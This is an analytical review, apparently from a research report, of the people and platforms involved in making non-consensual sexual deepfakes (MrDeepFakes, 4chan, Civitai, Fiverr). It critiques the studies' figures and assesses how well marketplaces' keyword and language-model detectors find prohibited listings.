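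The lowest figure comes from Medeiros and colleagues, who found that 62 of 17,702 requests for content in the 4chan discussion received shared media in reply. This is probably an undercount. The researchers followed reply links between posts, so they would have missed results that an operator posted without linking to the request or sent privately. The software they used to label what each post did also made errors, most of which were missed labels. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels.

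The exact fulfillment rate of 0.4% is doubtful for another reason. The researchers write that most months had three fulfilled requests out of 100 to 200, which is incompatible with a total of 17,702 requests in less than six months. Even if the rate were ten times higher, 96% of requests would have gone unanswered.

The software labelled 111,470 posts in that discussion as sharing content, but operators there seem mostly to have posted what they themselves wanted to make. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the lack of answers may lead some requesters to learn to make fakes themselves or to use a commercial app.

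People came to the board that Cui and colleagues studied specifically to make and answer requests. The researchers compared the face in each request with the faces in the sexual fakes in the same thread and counted a match as a response. When a request had no photograph, they looked for fakes of the person it named. They found responses to 3,814 of the 16,876 requests, including 25.2% of those for celebrities and 21.7% of those for everyone else.

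This method misses fakes in which the face is unclear, so the researchers think the true rate is higher. It also misses fakes that operators sent privately. But it could wrongly count a fake of the same person that someone had posted for another reason. This is more likely for a famous actress than for a private individual, so it could explain some of the difference between the two rates.

Paid requests on MrDeepFakes almost always received an offer. On the 4chan request board, about one in five requests received a fake, posted publicly and free of charge. That still amounts to about 93 answered requests a day, 67 of them for people the classifier did not consider celebrities.

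There is no comparable figure for Civitai, because Ghosh and colleagues do not report separately how many bounties for real people ended in an award.

### Claims of consent that nobody can check

Some requesters say the photographs show themselves or their spouse. Ghosh and colleagues found four such cases among the 323 Civitai bounties. Three requesters said they wanted a model or image of themselves, and one seemed open to sexual results. The fourth said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request.

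A requester's claim to be asking on his wife's behalf is harder to check than a claim that he is the person in the photograph. A site could check his identity, for instance on a live video call, but that would not show whether his wife had consented. Having her private photographs would not show it either, because an abusive partner may have them too. The site would need to ask her directly, without him answering for her. Civitai's bounty system gave a requester's wife no way to confirm her consent, and she might never have learned that the bounty existed.

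On MrDeepFakes, a moderator told the man requesting a fake of himself that no rule prohibited it, but warned that nothing could stop a creator from posting the video on another site. Even a person who really does consent to a private video may therefore lose control of it. In the request for a fake of a partner, the seller delivered the video, and the public thread contains no sign that anyone asked for the partner's consent.

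## Data gatherers: photographs, training sets and likeness models

Moderators on MrDeepFakes told members that good pictures of the target's face were "the most important part of making a good deepfake". The face-swapping tools popular on the site learned a face mainly from the pictures the user supplied, and they worked poorly for angles or expressions missing from those pictures. Someone had to find a large and varied collection, discard the poor images and prepare the rest. Han and colleagues found that a fifth of the threads in the forum sections they studied concerned this material. The work takes more patience than technical skill, and a person can do it without running a generator.

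Newer generators need much less data. Their developers have already trained them on huge collections of images to model what people generally look like, so they need only enough data to capture what is particular to one person. The change was under way by late 2023. Members of MrDeepFakes had linked to 141 software projects, including 17 that Han and colleagues call "limited-data" tools, which are designed to work without a large collection. Some members thought these tools did well on simple videos, while others complained that they failed on complicated ones.

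By early 2026, an operator on the 4chan request board could often work from the photograph in the request. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had produced each fake, and the results suggest that a stock of material about the target still matters more for images than for videos. One image model, for which hobbyists have made many celebrity add-ons, accounted for 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. The leading video model, which can animate a photograph, accounted for 61.0% of celebrity videos and 70.7% of videos of other people.

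### Is data gathering a trade?

MrDeepFakes was a likely place to find people paying for photographs of targets as a separate product. Its tools needed a lot of material, it had its own currency, and its forum had three sections for paid requests, one each for celebrity image collections, collections showing sex workers, and trained models. But Han and colleagues found three threads in the celebrity section and none in the other two.

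Members mostly gave facesets away. Of 711 threads about sharing them, only two were labelled as paid, and more than four-fifths contained a link to a file-hosting site. Members who asked for a new faceset rarely got one, as the previous section noted, and only three of the 326 threads asking for one offered money.

The difference is probably due to labour, as Han and colleagues also suggest. Sharing a copy of an existing faceset takes its maker no extra work, while assembling a new one takes hours of dull work for somebody else's benefit. The collection of free facesets therefore grew around the people members already wanted to fake.

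There is some evidence that people were paid to gather facesets. One member wanted three or four good facesets a month and offered enough cryptocurrency to cover "some if not all your rent". Buyers who brought their own faceset could apparently get a video for less, although the researchers report this as an impression and give no figures. The price of a finished video may therefore have included payment for gathering the faceset. Verified creators could also sell "resources" for the site's tokens, and any sales arranged by private message would be missing from the data. A small private trade may have existed, but the public evidence suggests that members drew on a shared, free stock.

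Requesters did some of the gathering themselves. Thirty-one buyers offered creators their own material, but this count only roughly indicates how many supplied pictures of the target. It includes buyers who offered footage for a creator to insert the target's face into, and it leaves out those who just linked to her social media accounts or sent photographs later in private. Some buyers had material that no one else had, such as videos they had shot of musicians at concerts.

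Requesters on 4chan normally attach non-sexual photographs. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) that, before the current tools existed, people posted similar requests on the same board for fakes made with ordinary photo-editing software.

The regional radio presenter would probably not have been in the free facesets. In 2023, the man who wanted a fake of her might have had to collect the pictures himself or accept a cruder result. That inconvenience gave people outside the public eye some protection, which they have largely lost.

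### From facesets to likeness models

Anyone who downloads a faceset still has to train a generator on the face. The maker of a likeness model has already done that training, and is still a data gatherer, but one whose work is closer to the generator operator's.

Users of the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied talked much more about model files (LoRAs) than about collections of pictures (datasets). The researchers' software found LoRAs mentioned in 13,834 posts and datasets in 1,869. Mentions are an imperfect measure, since one file can come up many times and some LoRAs teach a style or a pose. However, the researchers also read the guides that members linked to each time they restarted the discussion, and through these found 156 LoRAs depicting 141 female celebrities and none depicting men.

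Cui and colleagues collected a larger set of 4,216 working links to models from the request board and guides linked there. The publishers had described 1,451 of these models as "not safe for work", and 864 of those were likeness models. Almost all of the 864 depicted famous women, and together they covered 492 people. The researchers did not sort the other 2,765 models this way, so the study does not show how many likeness models with innocent descriptions were circulating on the board.

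People on Civitai paid for model files, and LoRAs were the most common subject of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected. Likeness models made up at most 11% of the LoRA bounties, even if every bounty for a real person's likeness asked for a LoRA. A requester could offer a few dollars for a likeness model alone, and some freelance sellers also train models to order. Paid gathering seems more visible for models than for facesets.

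### Counting likeness models

The best-known count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They searched Civitai's database for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, four-fifths of which were LoRAs. An initial check suggested that nearly all models with this tag were meant to produce realistic images of an identifiable person.

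This is a count of files, and several files may depict the same woman. It depends on the tags uploaders chose, so it misses likeness models without the tag and may include a few that do not belong. The figure is probably about the right size, because another team reached a similar one. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 221,304 add-on models from Civitai and estimated that about 15%, or roughly 33,000, replicated particular individuals.

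The Oxford team searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, for files based on two popular families of image generator. They excluded files that few people had downloaded and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were likeness models, of which only 197 were on Hugging Face.

The number of the 34,439 models meant for sexual images is harder to establish. The institute's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), describes the models as "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women". The tags support this for a minority. About 14.5% of the models had a tag suggesting sexual appeal, and well under 1% had one for nudity or adult content. In the hand-labelled group, 257 models had names that signalled sexual content, usually because the person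 depicted had worked in pornography. Civitai did not allow sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave such words out. The tags therefore give only a minimum number of uploaders who had sexual uses in mind, and are little evidence of what people did with the files after downloading them.

A small group of uploaders posted a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had posted 975 models, while about half had posted only one. Money does not seem to have been the main motive. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, although this excludes bounties and private payments.

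Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the likeness models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The institute later added a note to its press release saying that Civitai's ban on likeness models would remove every model in the count.

### A "safe for work" file that enables abuse

In 2024, Civitai's policy prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". *Deepfakes on Demand* points out that the policy covered content visible on the site and did not expressly forbid a model of someone who had not consented. If someone had uploaded a model of the presenter with her name, a short description and four sample pictures of her in a winter coat, a moderator could correctly have left it up because the pictures complied with the policy. Most bounties for real people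 likewise counted as "safe for work" because of their pictures.

The sample pictures show what the uploader chose to generate and do not limit what the model can do. The file encodes the presenter's appearance, and a user can combine it with a general model that can produce sexual images. Civitai, the same site, also hosted files made for sexual content. The files that the Oxford team labelled by hand included at least 140 there whose names advertised such content without pointing to an identifiable person. Each of those might be acceptable on a site that allows adult material, and so might the portrait model. The abuse happens when somebody uses the two kinds of file together, probably on a home computer that neither Civitai nor the developer can see.

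Making a single-item check more accurate cannot prevent this, because such a check judges each file without regard to any other. The moderator in the example judged the pictures correctly. But the "safe for work" label only indicates whether visitors to the page will see anything explicit, and the presenter needs to know what strangers can make with her face.

Uploaders' descriptions of their models are not much more help. Some asked users not to make or publish sexual images, but the Oxford team found no sign that these uploaders had done anything to prevent it. Others hinted that their models tended to produce revealing clothes. Many files come with little information of any kind. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter of 63,288 LoRAs, which is one reason researchers have begun to examine the files themselves.

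No study has followed a particular "safe for work" likeness model from its page to a sexual image. The Oxford team decided on ethical grounds not to generate anything with the models they found, and the detector that Cui and colleagues used could identify a general model but not the add-on used with it. These files can clearly be used for abuse, and Cui and colleagues' results are consistent with widespread use of likeness models on 4chan, but the proportion of innocent-looking files that people use this way is unknown.

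### Consensual uses

A blanket ban on likeness models would also stop people who have good reasons to want one. An actor might license one to a film studio, an adult performer might use one of herself in her work, and someone else may just want flattering portraits. Wagner and Cetinic, who strongly criticise Civitai, acknowledge that personalised models offer artists new opportunities.

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, including hobbyists, sex workers and people who build the tools. Most described lawful motives such as sexual or creative expression, technical curiosity and earning a living. The researchers argue that no technical method can block abusive images while still allowing lawful sexual content, or even images of people in general. They also argue that some companies have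 responded to abuse with restrictions that affect lawful work.

These interviews justify AI-generated sexual content better than they justify likeness models, because someone can explore an unusual fantasy or learn how image generators work without copying a real person's face. Three of the 28 interviewees said they had made sexual images of real people without consent. They used some of the same techniques as the others, so a site could not have identified them by their methods. The researchers recruited from communities that prohibit such images, so three in 28 is not an estimate of how common this is.

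The case for consensual use is strongest when the model file stays private. A woman who makes a model of herself for portraits does not need to let strangers download it. If she publishes it, she is allowing anyone to make any image of her, a far broader permission than agreeing to a photograph. Some people might knowingly give that permission, but there is little evidence that many have. The Oxford team found no mention of the depicted person's consent in the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face, whose rules required it. Very few requesters on Civitai said they wanted a likeness of themselves.

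*Deepfakes on Demand* suggests, as a compromise, that sites ask uploaders for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. The actor and the adult performer could still publish their models. The rule would shut out fans making harmless pictures of a favourite singer, and satirists who would never get a politician's permission. Those losses are real, but a host cannot distinguish the fan's file from an abuser's, because the two may be identical, and the singer bears the risk if the host guesses wrong. For files that anyone can download, requiring consent seems the better default.

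### One file, many later users

Someone who answers a request with a finished image knows what it shows and roughly who wanted it, but the maker of a likeness model may not know what images people will make with it or who will want them. Wagner and Cetinic describe the models on Civitai as tools for making "limitless derivative content" rather than as end products. Ghosh and colleagues note that a LoRA made for one bounty can remain in use long after the requester has paid for it.

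The 34,439 models in the Oxford count had been downloaded an average of about 433 times each. The 100 most downloaded models accounted for just under 10% of the total, and the others still averaged about 390 downloads, so a few very popular files do not explain the overall average. These are not counts of users, because some people will have downloaded a file twice or never used it, but a single downloaded model can produce any number of images.

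Facesets were also reusable, and members of MrDeepFakes shared them for years. But a faceset was useful mainly to people with the skill and patience to train a face-swapping tool, while a likeness model is useful to anyone who can run an image generator, because its maker has already done the difficult part.

This separates the contributors in time as well as in place. Suppose an admirer of the presenter makes a model for a fan page, and two years later the man on the forum finds it and asks an operator to use it. The admirer never saw the request and could not have refused it. If he later deletes the file, copies that others have downloaded will still work. Within months of Civitai's ban, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of its models to another site, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. A host can act most effectively before the first download, when it may have no evidence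 of harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) holds the site that distributes a model, rather than its developer, mainly responsible for how accessible it is.

Rules about likeness models will most help people well known enough for strangers to want a model of them. Some users make models of private individuals and keep those models off public sites. One anonymous poster in the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied claimed, perhaps as a boast, to have made a model of every girl he knew. Other users no longer need a likeness model, because a video generator can work from a photograph the requester attaches. The requester then gathers the data, and no model host is involved in that step.

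## Generator operators: sellers, volunteers and teachers

Someone has to run the generator, whether the target's likeness comes as a faceset, a model file or a single photograph. On MrDeepFakes, very few members did. Han and colleagues collected about 611,000 forum profiles, but only 1,880 people had uploaded a video, and 657 of those had posted over 95% of the collection, an average of more than 60 videos each. The forum had a section for claiming credit, which suggests that some members uploaded videos made by other people.

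Even fewer members, about 228, replied to public requests, paid or unpaid. They answered eight each on average, but 10 to 15 of them answered far more than the rest. One seller replied to 531, or 43% of all the public requests on the forum. The busiest sellers often posted the same short message under one request after another, so it is unclear whether this seller fulfilled the most requests or only advertised the most.

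The group was small compared with the membership, but there was roughly one person answering requests for every three of the 707 people who publicly offered to pay. Other operators may have sold only in private.

Cui and colleagues found 61 named operators who had each posted at least five fakes on the 4chan request board in 41 days. Together they posted 4,981, or 20.7% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, about 19 a day, and the top ten posted almost two-thirds of the group's output. The remaining 79% came from people who used a name only a few times or posted as "Anonymous", which made their individual output impossible to count. They could be thousands of occasional users or a few dozen heavy ones, and might include some of the 61 posting without their names. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that the board "runs on a small cohort of active producers".

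The named operators also seem to attract requests. They started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests on the whole board peaked when the most prolific operator opened new threads. This is partly expected, because a thread that invites requests will collect them. But some people may ask only because they see an operator at work, in which case removing a prolific operator would reduce demand as well as supply. Others might then take over the work. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* gives some reason to expect this, because it found that output on three other sites did not fall below its predicted level after MrDeepFakes closed.

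The number of suppliers on Civitai is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues measured how concentrated bounties were among the people who posted them, but not among those who competed for the rewards.

*My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes operators who build and maintain bots that automatically generate sexual fakes and distribute them through Telegram channels. Reported prices were as low as 2,000 won for an image and about 13,000 won (roughly $10) for a video. Someone who runs a bot knows what it is for but may never look at an individual request, so a few such operators could serve a very large number of requesters without knowing who any of the targets are.

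### What sellers offer on Fiverr

Dawoud and colleagues confirmed 593 sexual gigs on Fiverr and found features that could enable deepfakes in 82.8% of them, or about 490. These features included face swaps, generation from a reference photograph and custom model creation. Sellers offered custom model training in 20.7% of the gigs, a service that the researchers say nobody had documented before in this form.

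These features do not prove abuse, because a customer who runs an account for an invented woman can use a face swap or a custom model to make her look the same in every picture. Many sellers were clearly looking for this kind of customer. Of the gigs, 54.2% mentioned OnlyFans, where creators sell mostly adult material to subscribers, and 29.5% mentioned Instagram. Such a customer may be deceiving subscribers about whether the woman exists, but this does not harm a real person in the way a sexual fake does unless the invented woman's face is copied from a real person.

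Only 1.4% of the gigs, about eight, explicitly involved reference photographs of real people. Dawoud and colleagues describe these gigs in one place as requiring such photographs and in another as allowing customers to submit them, which would suggest only that the sellers are willing to use a real person's likeness. Either way, the figure does not measure how often abuse happens, and the researchers say they could not determine whether any seller had produced non-consensual content.

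A few sellers appear to earn most of the money. Among gigs with a recorded sale, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 in the ordinary categories. The highest estimated income was $33,660, and the average was $575. The published percentages imply that about 264 gigs had made a sale. If so, the top gig earned more than a fifth of the total.

The exact coefficient is doubtful. The researchers also report that the top 10% of sellers earned 60.7% of the revenue. With that share, the Gini coefficient can be at most about 0.84, and even that would require about four-fifths of the sellers to have earned nothing, although everyone in the group had made a sale. The reported coefficient and revenue share may describe different groups of sellers, or one of them may be wrong.

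Both figures also rest on rough income estimates based on review counts. The estimates include gigs that offered both sexual and non-sexual work, so some of the reviews may be for ordinary portraits. It is fairly safe to conclude that income was very unequal, but not to say exactly how unequal.

### Reputation without legal names

Someone who pays a stranger for a sexual fake could lose the money if the seller disappears, and would probably not want to explain the purchase to a bank. Sellers on MrDeepFakes reassured buyers mainly by linking to their earlier videos or including stills from them. They did this in 365 replies to paid requests, almost a fifth of all sellers' replies.

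Buyers seemed to care more about these portfolios than about the site's formal signs of trust. Of the requests that Han and colleagues read closely, 12 asked to see earlier work, and only two asked for a verified creator or one with good reviews in the forum's review thread. Buyers also recommended sellers after a delivery. The person who requested a fake of a partner praised the seller for showing a sample early and making changes in response to comments.

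Two of the verified creators who sold videos also enforced the forum's rules as staff members and moderators. The moderator who warned buyers against cheap fakes also wrote that one competitor's work for a client had been poor enough to deserve a ban.

4chan has no badges or seller ratings, so operators build a reputation by answering requests in public, where everyone can judge the results. Six of the ten most prolific named operators had started at least one thread that set conditions for requests. These conditions specify what requesters should send and show that somebody intends to answer. They also let the operator choose the targets. One operator accepted only Asian women who were not celebrities, and another asked for women who were young and pretty. The operator and the requester therefore both decide who is abused.

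Sellers on Fiverr benefit from the site's reviews and seller ranks, and from its reputation as a place to hire designers. The site's reputation may matter more to new sellers, most of whom have no reviews. On Civitai, popularity can serve a similar purpose. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of 87,000 models and two million images on the site, which found that people who made abusive content often became more prominent.

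### What a persistent name leaves for an investigator

Sellers benefit from a reputation only if customers can recognise them again, and a recognisable seller is also easier to investigate. On MrDeepFakes, a username could connect years of uploads with the same person's forum posts and offers to buyers. More than 15,000 video descriptions linked to other sites, and about half of the links led to payment or subscription pages. Some of these pages belonged to mainstream companies such as PayPal and Patreon, which normally hold information about the people they pay. Another 21 descriptions mentioned WhatsApp, where accounts are tied to phone numbers. Bitcoin payments are public but do not include names, so the 292 published addresses would be most useful to an investigator who could match them with an exchange's customer records.

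Han and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify anyone, so their data show that investigators had many possible leads, but not how many would have revealed a legal name.

Fiverr shows each seller's country and needs further information to pay them. Of the sellers of sexual gigs, 27.1% were in the United States or the United Kingdom, nearly double the two countries' share in the ordinary categories. American and British authorities can probably reach those sellers more easily than an anonymous poster whose country is unknown.

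A name on 4chan is weaker evidence because the site does not register names, so two people could use the same one and one person could use several. But a name can still connect posts that would otherwise look unrelated. Medeiros and colleagues examined the ten named users whose posts drew the most replies and other reactions in the discussion they studied. Their software flagged between 1 and 15 posts by each of these users as referring to minors. Many of these posts may be about adults, as most flagged posts in the whole discussion were. An investigator who found one serious post could still use the name to look for others.

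Operators who want paid work usually have to give customers a way to reach them, which on 4chan means linking the name they post under to an account elsewhere. They can abandon both if they fear attention, but they lose the reputation that brought in customers. A volunteer who always posts as "Anonymous" has no such reputation and leaves outsiders much less to follow, although 4chan may still be able to link the posts through its IP logs.

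### Teachers and the people they teach

Some operators also teach others to make fakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes deepfake creation communities as an "entry point" where new users learn from experienced ones. Han and colleagues found that 80.6% of 3,256 MrDeepFakes threads asking technical questions received a reply, half of them within 3.4 hours. Members whose accounts were less than 45 days old started 39.3% of the threads.

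Teaching could also be a way to find customers. One member offered private tutoring alongside free guides for beginners, and the researchers suggest that some members were friendly to newcomers partly because they wanted clients. People can keep using a guide after its author has stopped answering questions, and the most popular guide on the forum had about two million views.

In the 4chan discussion, Medeiros and colleagues used the label "educator" for posts that shared tools and instructions or answered requests for them. Only 3,659 posts (1.3%) had this label, but about two-thirds of the posts that shared a resource drew at least one response, compared with 41.6% of those requesting a fake.

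The researchers also report that educators were linked to 56.3% of transitions into making fakes. Of the 391 people who had posted under a name, 172 had shared generated content, and 71 of those had first appeared in the data in some other role. The researchers counted these 71 as having become creators during the study. Forty of the 71 had interacted with an educator before sharing their first fake.

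In one of the 40 cases, a user asked for help with training a model, received a link to a guide, said thanks and later posted a first generated image. This is good evidence that the user sought instruction before making a fake. The other 39 interactions may not all have involved instruction, and the researchers do not show that users in those cases followed any advice they received.

The 56.3% also has no comparison figure, because the researchers do not report how many of the other 219 named users, who never shared a fake in the data, had interacted with an educator. If the share was also about 56%, contact with an educator would not help predict who becomes a creator. People who post often are more likely both to meet an educator and to share a fake, so some association would appear even if the teaching had no effect.

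The 71 may also not all have been new to making fakes. The data begin on 9 June 2025, and someone who had made fakes for years but whose first post after that date was a comment would look like a new creator. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56.3% may be too low because they could not count people who had become creators before June. But nobody knows how many of those earlier creators had met a teacher, so including them could raise or lower the percentage.

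Anonymity is a larger problem, because the calculation leaves out the more than 95% of posts that had no name attached. People who choose a name may be unusual, since they probably want recognition and take more interest in the community. The sample is also poorly suited to showing whether requesters become operators, because 99.2% of posts requesting fakes of celebrities were anonymous. Of the 71 people counted as transitions, 66 had started by joining in general discussion. A person who requested several fakes anonymously, learned to make them and then adopted a name would appear in the data only as a creator.

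Teaching takes place on both forums, and many people ask for it. Medeiros and colleagues recommend disrupting educators as one way to reduce abuse, which seems reasonable because a single guide can reach many people. Many of the guides they examined had gone offline by the time they submitted their paper. But the 56.3% figure does not show how many creators there would be without teachers.

### How separate the roles are

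The clearest division is between people who ask for fakes and people who make them. Most buyers on MrDeepFakes posted one request, while a few sellers answered dozens or hundreds. The two groups must overlap somewhat, but nobody can measure by how much on 4chan.

There is some evidence that people who make fakes specialize. Of the 488 verified creators on MrDeepFakes, 433 never replied publicly to a paid request, so many of them may have made videos without taking commissions. On the 4chan request board, 17 of the 61 named operators gave practical advice in the threads, and the other 44 apparently did not. The people who use public likeness models are also often not the people who made them.

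Other evidence points to one person doing several jobs. The ten named users that Medeiros and colleagues examined wrote 290 teaching posts and 2,969 posts that shared fakes or answered requests for them. All ten had written both kinds, but they were mainly operators who sometimes taught, and two had only one teaching post each. One of the ten also coordinated private groups. However, the researchers chose these users because their posts drew the most engagement, and someone with hundreds of posts is likely to have done a little of everything. Less active users may have had narrower roles.

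On MrDeepFakes, moderators and verified creators wrote guides for beginners. Several people who co-wrote the academic paper on the forum's favourite face-swapping tool also appeared to be active members, in roles that included administrator and verified creator. Some people may therefore have helped develop the software, run the forum and make the videos.

Sellers on Fiverr combine the jobs most openly. A seller who offers custom model training can take a customer's photographs, prepare them, train the model and generate the images. Almost a third of the sexual gigs named three or more tools, which suggests that many sellers handle several stages themselves. In the invented commission, one such seller would replace three of the four people, all but the man who asked for a fake of the radio presenter.

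None of the studies followed a commission from start to finish and identified everyone who contributed. The available evidence suggests that two people, a requester and an operator, usually do most of the work. Others who contribute often do so through a file or guide they published earlier.

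## What a marketplace can detect in its own listings

When one Fiverr seller receives a customer's photographs, trains a model and generates the images, the whole order may pass through Fiverr's servers. Fiverr can then compare the photographs with the customer's messages, the payment and the seller's public page, whereas an outside researcher can see only the public page.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Can outside researchers see it? |
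|---|---|---|
| Text of a listing or request | An offer of sexual content or a request for it, sometimes with the target's name | Yes, while the page is public |
| Example images | Sexual content, or a real person's face | Yes, while the page is public |
| Reference photographs | Whose likeness the customer wants | On Civitai, if attached to a bounty; on Fiverr, no |
| Account history | Earlier requests, sales, warnings and complaints | Only public posts, reviews and joining dates |
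| Payments | Who paid whom, and how often | Only advertised prices and rewards |
| Links between accounts | Which requesters and sellers deal with each other, and which accounts one person may control | Only public replies and entries |

The signals hidden from the public are often the most informative. A gig that offers realistic portraits proves little, but an order containing the radio presenter's photograph and a request for a sexual version shows nearly everything except whether she consented. The company may also know who the seller is. According to Fiverr's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview*, freelancers who use the site as a business must verify their identity, but those who say it is not their main job can avoid this.

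Companies publish little about how they use these signals. Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024*, which EU law required, describes tools that look for suspicious keywords, apply fixed rules and use models trained on reviewers' past decisions. Between mid-February and the end of 2024, Fiverr acted against prohibited services in 22,199 cases that automated tools detected and another 29,866 that staff handled manually. These figures cover only the EU and do not separate sexual fakes from other banned services.

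Upwork, another freelance site, removed 827,265 job posts in a year for all kinds of violations. It says its newer systems, combined with human review, caught nearly 40,000 posts that its other models and user reports had missed. The number of posts that all of these methods missed is unknown.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged listings that deserved a flag, and recall is the share of listings deserving a flag that got one.

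precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all listings that should have been flagged

Suppose 100 listings on a site offer sexual content, and a filter flags 50 listings, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% (40 of 50 flags) and its recall is 40% (40 of 100 listings). A filter that flagged every listing would have perfect recall but wouldn't help moderators decide which listings to remove. Low precision wastes moderators' time and harms people who broke no rule, while low recall leaves prohibited listings online.

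### The Fiverr test

Dawoud and colleagues gave the text of each gig to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, and asked whether the seller offered sexual content. To check the answers, a researcher read the full pages of 200 gigs, half adult and half not, including their sample images. The team also tested two keyword lists.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list of explicit terms | 92.3% | 34.2% |
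| Broad list of 21 terms | 67.8% | 58.1% |
| Language model | 100% | 71.4% |

The language model flagged none of the non-adult gigs. Unlike a list of words, it can distinguish an offer from a refusal. The researchers found 810 gigs by searching for adult services, and the model ruled out 217 of them, including some whose sellers had used an adult term only to say that they did not do such work. A site that relied on the broad list might have punished those sellers.

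Keyword lists are a weak baseline, however. *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (Tran, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) compared language models with older classifiers trained on labelled examples, using 4,178 texts from dark-web sites. The better language model did about as well as the older methods at deciding whether a text was illicit, and much better at sorting texts into 40 categories. A marketplace may therefore not need a language model to find openly adult listings, but might need one to tell gigs for invented characters from gigs that accept photographs of real people.

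The Fiverr paper also analyses 57 adult gigs that the model missed, a number that does not fit the reported recall. If the model found 71.4% of 100 adult gigs, it missed about 29. The published margin of error matches 70 correct flags out of 98, which would mean 28 misses. Applying the 28.6% miss rate to all 200 gigs gives about 57, so someone may have used the whole sample instead of its adult half, but this is a guess.

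If the model had missed 57 of the 100 adult gigs, its recall would have been 43%, worse than the broad keyword list. That is hard to believe, because the model flagged 625 of the study's 1,838 gigs. At 43% recall, about two-thirds of the gigs it didn't flag would have been adult, even though 285 of the unflagged gigs were for logo design. A recall of around 71% is more plausible. A smaller problem is that neither keyword list's recall corresponds to a whole number of gigs out of 98 or 100, possibly because the researchers didn't test all three methods on the same gigs.

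The breakdown of the misses is therefore only a rough guide. In 24 of the 57, the sexual content was visible in the images but absent from the text. Another 23 used indirect or disguised wording, and ten presented an ordinary service with adult work available on request. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that better instructions to the model would not have helped because the information was missing from the text, but this is true only of the first group. The other 33 gigs contained some wording that a reader could interpret. The researchers had told the model to flag only explicit evidence and to choose "not adult" when unsure, so their caution caused some of the misses. Newer models would probably recognise more of the indirect wording, and many can also examine images.

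Checking images also requires deciding what counts as adult content. Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the example images in Civitai bounties and compared the results with Civitai's own ratings. The two systems agreed on 77% of bounties. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers treated the mildest of Civitai's three adult ratings as safe, so some of the disagreement was about borderline images.

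### Why the results may not hold across the site

Half of the gigs in the test were adult, but the model flagged only 3.1% of gigs in Fiverr's ordinary categories, and this difference affects precision. Suppose 310 of 10,000 gigs are adult and the model finds 221 of them. It wrongly flagged none of the 100 non-adult gigs in the test, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3.6%. At that rate, it would also flag 349 non-adult gigs, and most of its flags would be wrong. The real error rate is probably much lower, since the model flagged none of the logo gigs, but logos are easy to tell apart from sexual content. A better test would include many more lawful listings that resemble adult ones.

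A model's recall depends on what the adult gigs are like, not on how common they are. Suppose a model finds 90% of adult gigs with explicit text and 10% of those without it. If three-quarters of the adult gigs in a sample have explicit text, its recall will be 70%. On a site where only half do, its recall will be 50%.

The researchers found most of their adult gigs by looking for adult terms, so the test probably under-represents gigs without them, which suggests that recall across Fiverr is lower than 71.4%. Recall may be higher for newly submitted gigs, however, because the test included only gigs that had survived Fiverr's own moderation. If Fiverr had already removed the most obvious ones, the remaining ones were harder to detect. To measure recall properly, Fiverr would need to have people check a random sample of all submissions, including those its filters rejected.

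Even with perfect recall on this test, the model could miss cases of abuse, because it screened for adult content rather than lack of consent. It would correctly flag a gig for sexual pictures of an invented woman, but would pass a gig for ordinary portraits whose seller privately agreed to make a sexual fake of the presenter.

### Civitai's notice: detection without enforcement

Because Civitai allows adult content, checking whether a bounty asks for content depicting a real person is more useful than checking whether it asks for adult content. Ghosh and colleagues used an AI model to find requests for real people. When the model was given both text and images, its precision was 95%, with a reviewer confirming 299 of its 315 flags. For bounties with adult-rated images, the model was given only the text, and the reviewer confirmed 24 of 31 flags, or 77%. Its flags were therefore less reliable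 for the bounties where a mistake mattered most. The model's recall on the full collection is unknown.

Civitai marked some of these requests with a notice about real people on the bounty page. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the 299 "safe for work" bounties for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 "not safe for work" ones (58.3%). With so few cases, the underlying rate for the second group could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, but the gap between the two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance.

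Civitai may have failed to detect the ten adult bounties without the notice. It has not explained how it assigned the notice, and may have used an automated check or relied on what requesters declared. If it relied on declarations, requesters who wanted sexual images had an obvious reason not to disclose that.

Civitai failed to enforce its notice on the 14 marked requests. The notice allowed only work-safe images, but Civitai had identified each request as being for a real person, and its own rating system had classed at least one example image on each page as adult. A simple rule comparing the two labels could have sent all 14 to a moderator without new technology.

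Civitai's ban of August 2024 should have made enforcement easier, because the notice then identified pages that broke the rules, whatever their images showed. Ghosh and colleagues report that requests continued, but not how many people posted after the ban, so the ban may have reduced requests considerably. Some of the remaining pages may have been old bounties that nobody had removed. Leaving those up is less serious than accepting new requests, because removing the page would not take back a model that the requester had already received.

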